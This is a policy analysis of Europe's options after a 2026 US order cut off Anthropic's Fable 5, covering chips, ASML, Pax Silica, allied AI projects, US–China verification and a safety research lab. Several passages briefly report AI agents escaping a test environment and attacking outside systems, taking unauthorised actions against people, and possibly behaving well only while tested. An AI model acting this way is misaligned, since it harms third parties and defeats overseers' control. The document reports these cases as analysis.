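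It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. When someone in Warsaw asks Fable 5 a question, only the answer crosses the border, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a likely government reply, that foreigners could collect enough answers to train a rival model, a method called distillation. It finds this unconvincing, because the rules do not restrict releasing ordinary software to foreigners in the United States just because someone could, with effort, work out its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

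These legal doubts would not much help a European laboratory that needed chips. An order to stop Nvidia's deliveries would have a firmer legal basis than the order Anthropic obeyed within hours, because chips are physical goods and the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones for years.

### European governments appeal

On 14 June, the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that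 there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

The G7 met that week in Évian, France. Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist", urged Washington not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French AI, as Newsday (2026) reported. Ursula von der Leyen argued that sharing the models was in both sides' interest. According to The National (2026), European leaders hoped the United States would recognise "trusted partners", countries or companies allowed to use the most advanced models. The EU also held talks with the White House.

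These appeals had no clear effect on the outcome. Donald Trump's view of Anthropic appeared to soften after he met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Évian, so Macron's most useful contribution may have been hosting the summit.

Leicht thinks Europeans misread the order as a decision about them. On this account, the administration wanted to shut down Fable 5 for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool quickly available. Americans also lost access, which fits this reading, though Anthropic chose to comply that way. The letter referred to foreign intelligence services, and some unconfirmed reports mentioned a fear that a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak. On either explanation, Europe was not the target and could do little about the order.

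The shutdown probably did little economic damage. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted on 19 June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable, was still available, and that European public services had not yet built much on the leading American models. It also correctly predicted that access would return, partly because the order stopped Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the company's own models. A similar order in five years could do far more harm if hospitals and tax offices rely on one supplier by then.

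European researchers disagreed about the remedy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replies that Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, backed by investment in data centres and credible trade threats. But a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey its government. Röttger's approach would also need a promise from Washington, with consequences if Washington broke it.

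### What else Washington could withhold

The United States is both Europe's main partner in AI and its largest potential vulnerability, according to Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026), in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*. Their survey for CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, covers the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries. They found American suppliers or investors at almost every level:

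- **Chips:** Nearly every AI infrastructure project in Europe uses Nvidia hardware. The EU's public supercomputers are based on American and Japanese systems, which European firms assemble and operate.
- **Capital:** Foreign investors finance most of Europe's new AI data centres, with Americans providing the largest share. Americans also provide most of the foreign money in European AI start-ups.
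- **Services:** European businesses run on American models and office software, and American companies provide most of the AI training courses.
- **Defence:** European armed forces depend more deeply on American systems than on those of any other partner.

Cloud computing lets customers rent computers and software over the internet. Volt Europa's *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* (2026) puts foreign providers' share of cloud computing in the EU at roughly 70 per cent. Volt is a political party campaigning for European digital independence, so the figure is best taken as a rough guide.

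The effects would differ in speed and severity:

| If Washington restricted | Immediate effect | Europe's likely fallback |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Users lose access overnight | Other American models, if still available, or open ones |
| Cloud services | Offices lose software and perhaps access to their data | European providers, after a difficult move |
| New AI chips | Existing data centres keep running | Ageing chips for a few years |
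| Investment | Planned data centres stall | Public money or other foreign investors |
| Security guarantees | Computers keep working, but governments come under pressure | Higher defence spending, over many years |

Washington might also combine several forms of pressure. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that even a cautious coalition of middle powers could face new conditions on chip licences and cloud contracts, pressure through security ties, and trade measures on chips and chipmaking equipment under Section 232, a US law on imports that threaten national security.

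Washington would have little reason to put its commitment to NATO at risk over a laboratory as small as EFAI, but it would have a stronger motive to do so over a project that could challenge American companies. The pressure would also fall unevenly, because Finland and Poland, two of EFAI's seven founders, border Russia and have more to fear from a weaker American guarantee than Luxembourg does.

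Bringing in more middle powers would not solve the chip problem. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and industry, which plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Japan could contribute excellent industrial data to a European laboratory, but both partners would still need Washington's permission to buy their next computers. Brookings suggests that they jointly keep a reserve of chips, make their software easy to move between providers, and maintain open models as a backup. The reserve would be expensive and would lose value as new chips came out, so it would help only temporarily.

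### ASML and Europe's other leverage

Europe's best-known means of retaliation is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Nvidia designs its AI chips but relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and TSMC needs ASML's machines.

If Washington stopped Nvidia's sales to Europe and the Dutch government responded by blocking ASML's exports, the damage to chip production would be gradual. TSMC would still have the machines it had already bought, but it would run short of spare parts and could not expand. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea, which Europe would want as partners, would be hurt first, while American companies would feel most of the damage later. Europe would also be harming the factories that make the chips it wanted to buy.

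If Europe restricted ASML's exports, the United States could retaliate against the company, which makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. The decision to restrict exports would belong to the Dutch government, since EU member states issue their own export licences. So far Washington has had more success than Europe in using ASML for its own purposes. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped the company from sending its most advanced machines to China in 2019.

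The threat of an ASML embargo could plausibly deter the United States from banning all chip sales to Europe, but an embargo would have been far out of proportion to losing one model for 19 days. Brookings advises against using such dependencies as leverage, because that would invite a confrontation that a sensible coalition should avoid. It would rather rely on both sides knowing they need each other. This is sound advice for normal times, but it doesn't tell Europe what to do if an American government acts without considering its allies.

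AI Frontiers suggests that Europe could become more useful to American AI companies by offering them computing power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor, which shows how scarce computing power had become. If Anthropic relied on data centres in France and Finland, it would have a stronger reason to lobby against cutting off Europe. But Europe would have to build those data centres with American chips, and its own laboratory could not use any capacity rented to Anthropic.

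### Joining Pax Silica

The EU also tried to protect its access to chips by joining Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for AI, from minerals to chip factories and data centres. According to ITIF (2026), the group had seven founding signatories in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and 25 signatories by August 2026.

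France at first held up the EU's entry. On 27 March 2026 it refused to support a mandate for the Commission to negotiate, fearing that the group would mainly serve American economic interests and strengthen American dominance, Paulic reported in *Semiconductors*. France dropped its opposition after the Commission gave guarantees about EU unity and member states' role in steering EU participation. Member states' representatives approved the mandate on 3 June without discussion. A senior Commission official travelled to the United States to sign on 23 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

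Joining places few formal obligations on the EU. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes the declaration as not legally binding and says it leaves European export controls and the EU's freedom to regulate intact. Members promise to cooperate on materials, manufacturing and infrastructure and to reduce risky dependencies. The Commission said it would ask Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. Even a firm promise on chips would not have helped with Fable 5, because the June order restricted a model rather than chips.

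Membership may limit Europe more in practice than the text suggests. In August Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter that said signing Pax Silica was a commitment countries could not combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Taipei Times (2026) links the draft to American alarm that Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and a new Chinese-led AI organisation. The department would not comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it planned to send the letter.

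The draft did not name China, and Brookings argues that its wording could cover projects that have nothing to do with China. EFAI's research on robots would probably not fall under it. A European-led project that brought in Japan and South Korea to reduce their need for American models might well do so, and both countries would have to consider how Washington would react. Membership also weakens Europe's claim to neutrality as a would-be broker, because Europe has joined one side's supply-chain group.

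### Should the United States lead the project?

If Europe depends so heavily on the United States, it could ask to join an American-led project. The partnership Belfield proposed before the June cut-off would offer allied democracies a place.

Belfield accepts the comparison with CERN on cost but thinks it fails on security. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station could include rivals because they were mainly scientific and had few military uses. Members of a frontier AI project might steal the models, so Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

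Belfield compares an American-led allied project with one run by companies and one run by a single government. Belfield judges the allied project best for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. It ranks second for security, because more participants means more potential spies, and last for feasibility. The comparison does not include a project led by Europe.

The United States would gain money and resources from its allies, including Dutch lithography machines and British and Canadian researchers. Belfield argues that involving allies would also make the project less frightening to China, because an American president could not easily persuade them to join a secret surprise attack. The allies would gain a share in technology that they could not afford alone.

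Belfield would prefer an AI project modelled on the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with several allies. The allies belonged to three tiers, and those that contributed more had better access to the technology and contracts. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions in the AI project and only notify or consult the allies. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies that disliked a decision could object or leave.

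If the United States excluded its allies, they could pool their chip technology, talent and energy in a coalition like Leicht's. Belfield considers this a second-best option, useful mainly as a bargaining threat, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection that European forces would struggle to replace.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a more generous form of American leadership. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system from 1964. Its members held shares and voted roughly in proportion to them. Comsat, the company representing the United States, began with 61 per cent of the shares and managed the system. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40 per cent. Forethought prefers this precedent to CERN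 because it expects people to use advanced AI, like satellites, mainly for commercial purposes.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a project that would have a monopoly on developing human-level AI. Its rules would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any simple-majority vote alone. The members would divide control over the computers and the model's weights. If cutting off a member required a two-thirds majority, the United States would need allies with roughly another 15 per cent of the votes.

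The June cut-off supports Belfield's view of where power lies, since European governments could neither prevent the order nor replace the model. But it weakens the case for trusting Washington with the final decision. A French engineer in Belfield's project could lose access to the model they worked on, as Anthropic's foreign employees did. Leaving the project would be a poor remedy for the allies, because they would already have paid for computers on American soil.

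An allied project could still be safer for Europe than buying access from a company. Members might have treaty rights, and shutting out foreign staff would damage a project in which Washington had invested heavily. The best protection would be a working copy of the model in Europe, like the F-35s that allies keep at their own air bases. Belfield's security rules make that unlikely, since each extra copy would give China another chance to steal the model. MacAskill's divided control would suit Europe better, but an administration that refused Britain an exemption for a commercial model would probably be reluctant to accept it.

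Intelsat also shows how a leading country can use its position to restrict its partners. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie communications satellites. Washington agreed only if the satellites were used for experiments and did not compete commercially with Intelsat. Europeans responded by building their own rocket, Ariane, which took about six years from approval to its first flight in 1979. AI models now change far faster than satellites did then.

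## Brokering between rivals: the Iran nuclear deal and the US–China AI talks

A broker between the United States and China would have to offer something that both governments wanted and could not easily arrange between themselves, but it would not need a frontier model. CFG proposes that Europe could supply the tools for verification. Europe's most relevant experience is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, where it ran the talks well but could not hold the United States to the agreement. The United States and China have so far held their talks on AI without Europe.

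### What a broker would do

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its previous models had passed a shared set of safety tests. A broker could help them reach the agreement, and could then take on several jobs in running it:

| Job | What the broker needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Convene talks | Diplomats and a venue | The two sides can meet without a broker |
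| Hold shared tests, data or compute | A secure data centre and staff who can run frontier models | A leak, or interference by the host government |
| Track chips | Chipmakers' cooperation and equipment in both countries | Unregistered chips |
| Inspect sites | Engineers with a right of entry | Each side fears that inspectors will learn its secrets |

Convening talks is ordinary diplomacy, but the other jobs need technical staff who understand frontier AI well enough to notice when a company or government is cheating. Even holding the test questions is a serious responsibility, because a developer who saw them in advance could train a model on the answers.

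### Checking a data centre from outside

CFG wants EU institutions to host the verification infrastructure, which would include chip tracking and tamper-evident logs.

To track a chip, the broker's server would send it a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key installed at the factory and send back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is probably no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so the broker could confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far from one, and would need servers in both countries. Washington and Beijing would also have to trust the keys, which companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would install.

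Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a short code computed from the previous entry, so if an operator changed an earlier record, every later code would stop matching the inspector's copy. The log would not reveal unrecorded training runs, so the broker would also need to know where nearly all the chips were.

The number of chips that a cheat would have to hide is easy to estimate. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in training, a run at the limit would take:

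10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Finishing the run in three months would take about 32,000 chips. That is 3 per cent of the American total and 14 per cent of the Chinese total that Abecassis and colleagues took from a database in October 2025. A register that missed one American chip in thirty could miss the entire run. A cheat willing to wait a year would need only 8,000 chips.

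The limit would also soon be outdated. Negele and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute. The limit would have to fall to about 10²⁵ operations to stop the same model, and a cheat would need to hide only about 3,600 chips for three months. Even the original limit would miss many current models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has written that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An agreement based only on compute would therefore need constant revision, and the broker would need experts to advise on each change.

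Europe has some of these experts, but probably too few. CFG ranks verification among its hardest proposals to implement and says the tools need sustained research before anyone can use them. Negele and colleagues found that European policymakers often rely on outside sources to judge technical claims, because Europe has no leading frontier company. They say the EU AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the EU's AI law, is comparatively well staffed but has a limited budget and a narrow mandate. More cautiously than CFG, they recommend that the Commission's president order a study of how Europe should prepare for advanced AI, including how the EU could become a trusted actor in governing it.

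### Do the rivals need a third party?

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but they used no broker to verify a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This precedent casts doubt on CFG's argument that the United States and China cannot build a credible verification system themselves, because neither would trust the other's checks.

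CFG's case is stronger for AI than for missiles, because an inspector inside a data centre might learn how a rival trains its models. Both sides might prefer an inspector with no use for that knowledge. This favours a broker without a frontier laboratory, so Europe's weakness in AI is a modest advantage.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, developed equipment to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from weapons without revealing secret details of the weapon's design. They made good technical progress, but the governments never used the system. Europe could likewise spend years building tools that work well for an AI agreement that is never signed.

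### Europe as convener of the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal is a better test of Europe as a broker than Cold War Vienna, because European diplomats ran the Iran negotiations themselves. CFG compares Europe's possible role with Vienna's but does not use the Iran deal as a precedent. The Iran comparison is imperfect because Iran was much weaker than the countries it negotiated with, while the United States and China are closer to equals.

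Britain, France and Germany opened talks with Iran in 2003, when the United States was unwilling to negotiate. The United States, Russia and China joined the effort in 2006, and the EU's foreign policy chief came to lead the talks on behalf of all six countries. The six reached an interim agreement with Iran in 2013 and the full deal in Vienna in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and close inspection, and in return the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. Keeping Russia in the group after it annexed Crimea in 2014 was a diplomatic achievement.

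American and Iranian officials had also met secretly outside Europe, in Oman, where they prepared much of the interim agreement. Both sides trusted Oman to keep quiet, although it had no nuclear laboratory and no vote in the talks.

The 2015 deal gave the EU a continuing role. The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the Joint Commission, a committee that handled disputes among the eight participants: Iran, the six countries and the EU itself. The IAEA carried out the inspections. If Iran refused the inspectors access to a suspicious site and talks failed, any five of the eight participants could decide what Iran had to do, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had just enough votes.

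The EU was therefore the coordinator and also held the vote the Western countries needed for a majority. Iran accepted this because it badly wanted relief from sanctions. China has no comparable reason to accept a committee on AI in which the United States and its allies have a built-in majority.

The EU also remained useful after the deal began to fail. In 2021, when Iran refused to meet American officials directly, the EU diplomat Enrique Mora carried proposals between delegations in separate Vienna hotels. The talks ended without an agreement, but they could hardly have taken place without an intermediary.

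### What Europe could not guarantee

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Trump objected to the terms themselves, including their expiry dates and their failure to cover Iran's missiles. A government can therefore leave an agreement it no longer wants even when verification shows that the other party is complying.

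The United States then restored sanctions that also threatened foreign companies trading with Iran. In August 2018 the EU updated its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project in which it held just over half the shares, explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. For such a company, losing access to dollars was a much greater danger than a European fine.

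Iran's national airline ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus, but they contained enough American parts to need US export licences. Airbus had delivered three when the US revoked the licences. A European verification centre that ran on Nvidia chips would depend on American permission in much the same way.

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a company meant to let trade with Iran continue without bank transfers between Europe and Iran. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and a French company bought Iranian pistachios for the same amount, the French buyer would pay the German seller. A partner body in Iran would arrange for the Iranian medicine buyer to pay the pistachio seller.

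INSTEX completed only one transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods reportedly worth about €500,000. The EU and Iran had traded that much roughly every 15 minutes in 2017. Companies feared American punishment even when the payment itself was safe. The European shareholders closed INSTEX in 2023.

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, once it was clear that Europe could not deliver the promised trade. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the deal's "snapback" procedure, which restores earlier United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them lifted, so a veto cannot stop their return. Russia and China proposed a delay but won only 4 of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned that September. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid.

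The three European governments had good grounds for acting, since Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. But Beijing saw countries that had begun as brokers enforce sanctions over its objections. A year later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed directly with each other that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

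In an AI agreement, Europe could similarly chair the committee and perhaps run the tests, but it could not compensate China if Washington withdrew and tightened its chip controls. A broker might discourage withdrawal by holding a large deposit from each side, which either government would lose if it left. However, China would surely be wary of keeping its deposit in Europe, because the EU froze about €200 billion belonging to Russia's central bank in 2022, even though the freeze was a defensible response to an invasion.

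### The American and Chinese talks

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is a reason to talk directly, because a broker would make it harder for each side to gather the information it wanted.

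Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House did not say what would count as an incident. It announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), still called it AI. Neither text gives a role to a third party.

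Before Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share AI testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

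Europe had no part in these talks. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero says that Europe has no seat even when the subject is slowing AI down. The Shenzhen meeting took place at the summit of an Asia-Pacific group that has no EU members. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 in Miami. The EU attends the G20, but that does not give it a place in their private meeting.

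The US and China have so far agreed on little that needs a broker. They can exchange views and call each other without one. A rule about humans in military decisions would be much harder to check, and neither army is likely to give a European inspector the necessary access to its command systems.

An agreement to slow the development of frontier models would create more work for a broker. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for such a slowdown, and Ursula von der Leyen endorsed the idea on 16 September 2026. But Trump rejected it, and García Herrero argues that China has little reason to accept a limit while it is catching up and adding electricity capacity faster than the United States. Amodei's plan also includes tighter export controls meant to preserve the democracies' lead, so Beijing would see a European inspector who enforced it as protecting American superiority.

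Washington is also wary of international institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The administration might still accept a narrow arrangement with China that suited it, but an inspectorate run by EU institutions sounds close to what Kratsios warned against.

European governments have had more success at bringing people together. In November 2023 Britain persuaded the United States, China and the EU to sign the same declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park. At France's summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain refused. The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in 2024, and unofficial contacts continue. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, recorded at a United Nations conference in the city, R. David Edelman draws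 on seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Such meetings help the two sides' experts understand each other, but they do not require Europe's chips or a European laboratory.

The EU is also moving slowly. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, six months after the Beijing summit. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed the need for international cooperation on AI and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.

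### How China sees Europe

Chinese officials often encourage Europe to pursue "strategic autonomy", by which they mostly mean independence from the United States. Since 2019, the EU has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival, and Chinese officials have objected to that description. These positions suggest that Beijing thinks Europe is not neutral enough.

*The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, argues that a seat in negotiations depends on hard power, above all computing power and chips, and that Europe is falling behind in both. It is commentary, not government policy, and the newspaper likes to mock Europe, but the argument directly contradicts CFG's view that a trusted Europe could be influential without leading in AI. The article also expresses hope for a Europe that does not depend on any third party, so the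 author does not seem to consider it independent yet.

The EU's membership of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, supports that view. Europeans do not follow Washington in everything, as the title of Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) indicates, but occasional disagreement does not make a US ally neutral.

China would also rather host an international body than rely on a European one. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government offered Shanghai as its headquarters. García Herrero dates its founding to 29 July 2026 and describes it as an intergovernmental body focused on open-source models and developing countries. Hosting the body in Shanghai lets China help write the rules before others join, an advantage that CERN gave Western Europe. But a body led by either China or the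 United States cannot be a neutral broker between them.

A gap between the two groups therefore remains, but Europe is not the only candidate to fill it. CFG itself cites the Singapore Consensus, a list of AI safety research priorities for which Singapore brought together a broad coalition of researchers. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, but it has close ties with China and no AI law that fines American companies.

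### A regulator as a broker

The EU's strongest role in AI is as a regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had attacked three other organisations. The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, asked both companies how they contain and test their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient.

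On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

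A Chinese official could take these cases as evidence that Brussels does not simply protect American companies. An American official could see a foreign authority that has no frontier company of its own to worry about and has chosen two American ones as its first targets. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, so the Commission may be treating Chinese companies the same way. But the two companies in the press reports are both American, as are most of the companies CFG lists as signatories of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and none of those listed is Chinese. The EU's influence as a regulator therefore falls mainly on American companies, while a broker would need comparable access to both countries' laboratories.

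Regulation could still give Europe some of the technical knowledge a broker needs. An office that studies how an AI agent escaped from a test environment will learn what to look for in future escapes, without having to train a frontier model. García Herrero notes that the EU's AI law already provides for model evaluation and incident reporting, two of the things Amodei wants. But the law exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. This is a serious gap because an inspector checking an agreement on frontier AI would most want to see models before their release, when the EU's powers are least certain.

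The two roles also conflict. A company that admits a mistake to an inspector will not want the same institution to fine it for that mistake. Europe could reduce this problem by setting up a separate verification body under a treaty and forbidding it to share confidential findings with the AI Office. The United States and China would need seats on the body's board, and the Commission would have to give up control of it. CFG, however, wants EU institutions to be the hosts.

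The Commission could also improve its reputation for fairness by pursuing Chinese cases as firmly as American ones. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot, also acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation in 2026. If EU law allows a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over such an incident, Washington will expect the Commission to examine Moonshot too.

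## A project for safety research only

An international project could work only on AI safety and leave American and Chinese companies to build the strongest models. Much of its work would be alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It could also design better tests and safeguards that limit the damage when alignment fails. Britain already hosts a fund for this kind of research, the Alignment Project, with Canadian, Australian and American partners.

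### Cheaper and less threatening

A safety laboratory would need compute mainly for experiments. If it employed 200 people at CFG's average of €500,000 a year and rented 5,000 chips at €2 an hour, staff would cost €100 million a year and chips about €88 million. The total would be close to EFAI's starting cash of €200 million a year.

Several European governments could each pay that alone, so cost is a weaker reason for sharing a safety laboratory than for sharing a frontier one. A better reason is that researchers who cannot see each other's work repeat it and leave the same gaps, as *An international collaborative hub for advancing AI safety* argues. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, also concludes that an international body would suit research on AI risks better than a national one.

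The laboratory could publish most of its results, because a method for catching a model that deceives its users does more good if every developer adopts it. Members would therefore have less to fear from admitting a new country than they would in a project to build a frontier model, which loses commercial value when rivals can copy it. They would still have to keep some work secret, such as prompts that get a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus.

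The US government would have little reason to object, because American companies could use the results and would face no new competitor. Britain launched the Alignment Project a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Chinese government could read the same papers. Both governments might become more concerned if the laboratory's findings led other countries to restrict American or Chinese companies' models.

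### Access to other people's models

Most of the models worth studying belong to American companies, and what researchers can learn depends on how much of a model they can see. A good way to check whether a lie detector for AI works is to have one team retrain a model to conceal a fact and another team try to discover the fact from patterns inside the model. Both teams need the model's weights for this, and an ordinary subscription would only let them read its answers.

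| Access | What researchers can study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to a closed model | Its answers, and its behaviour as an agent | The company or its government can end access |
| Open model | Its inner workings, and the effects of retraining it | It is usually months behind the frontier |
| Access inside a frontier company | The newest models, perhaps before release | The company decides who enters and what they may publish |

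One fair criticism is that a laboratory relying on open models would study outdated systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A lag of a few months matters less for research on basic methods than for a product, and researchers can test a method on several generations of models to see whether it works less well as models improve. But some failures may appear only in the most capable models, which might, for example, recognise a test and behave well only until it ends.

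AISI has better access to models than most. It advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But the charity Founders Pledge points out that the American and British institutes test models only because companies volunteer them. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the US government to test frontier models' hacking abilities before release, with developers giving American agencies up to 30 days of early access. A laboratory in London or Paris has no such arrangement, and the model cut-off later that month applied to Britain too.

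The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed in November 2026 that independent experts check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. The transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) also records the MP Liam Byrne complaining that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its safety work. Even researchers with excellent access may be unable to show other countries why they reached their conclusions, which is a serious drawback for an international project.

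A safety laboratory also needs secure computers of its own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. If such accidents happened at a safety project, the host would have to explain them to its neighbours, even though it had not built the models.

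### How the Alignment Project works

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR joined at the start, along with Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, two British public research funders and several philanthropic funders. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million of AWS computing credits, and venture capital for companies working on alignment.

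Australia's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the fund in February 2026, and its total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. The total is roughly a thousandth of CFG's three-year budget. At €2 per GPU-hour, the AWS credits would buy about 2.9 million hours, or 3 per cent of what EFAI expects each year. That is enough for about four experiments of 10²⁴ operations across all the projects, so most recipients have to choose questions that need little computing.

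One grant went to economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results would be easier to predict. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

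The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, and the fund supported 60. The recipients work in eight countries. Applicants could be of any nationality and work anywhere, subject to financial and legal checks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the selection. Applicants first sent a short outline, which AISI staff judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. An AISI researcher then helped each shortlisted team improve its proposal but took no part in the final assessment. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the funding decisions, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

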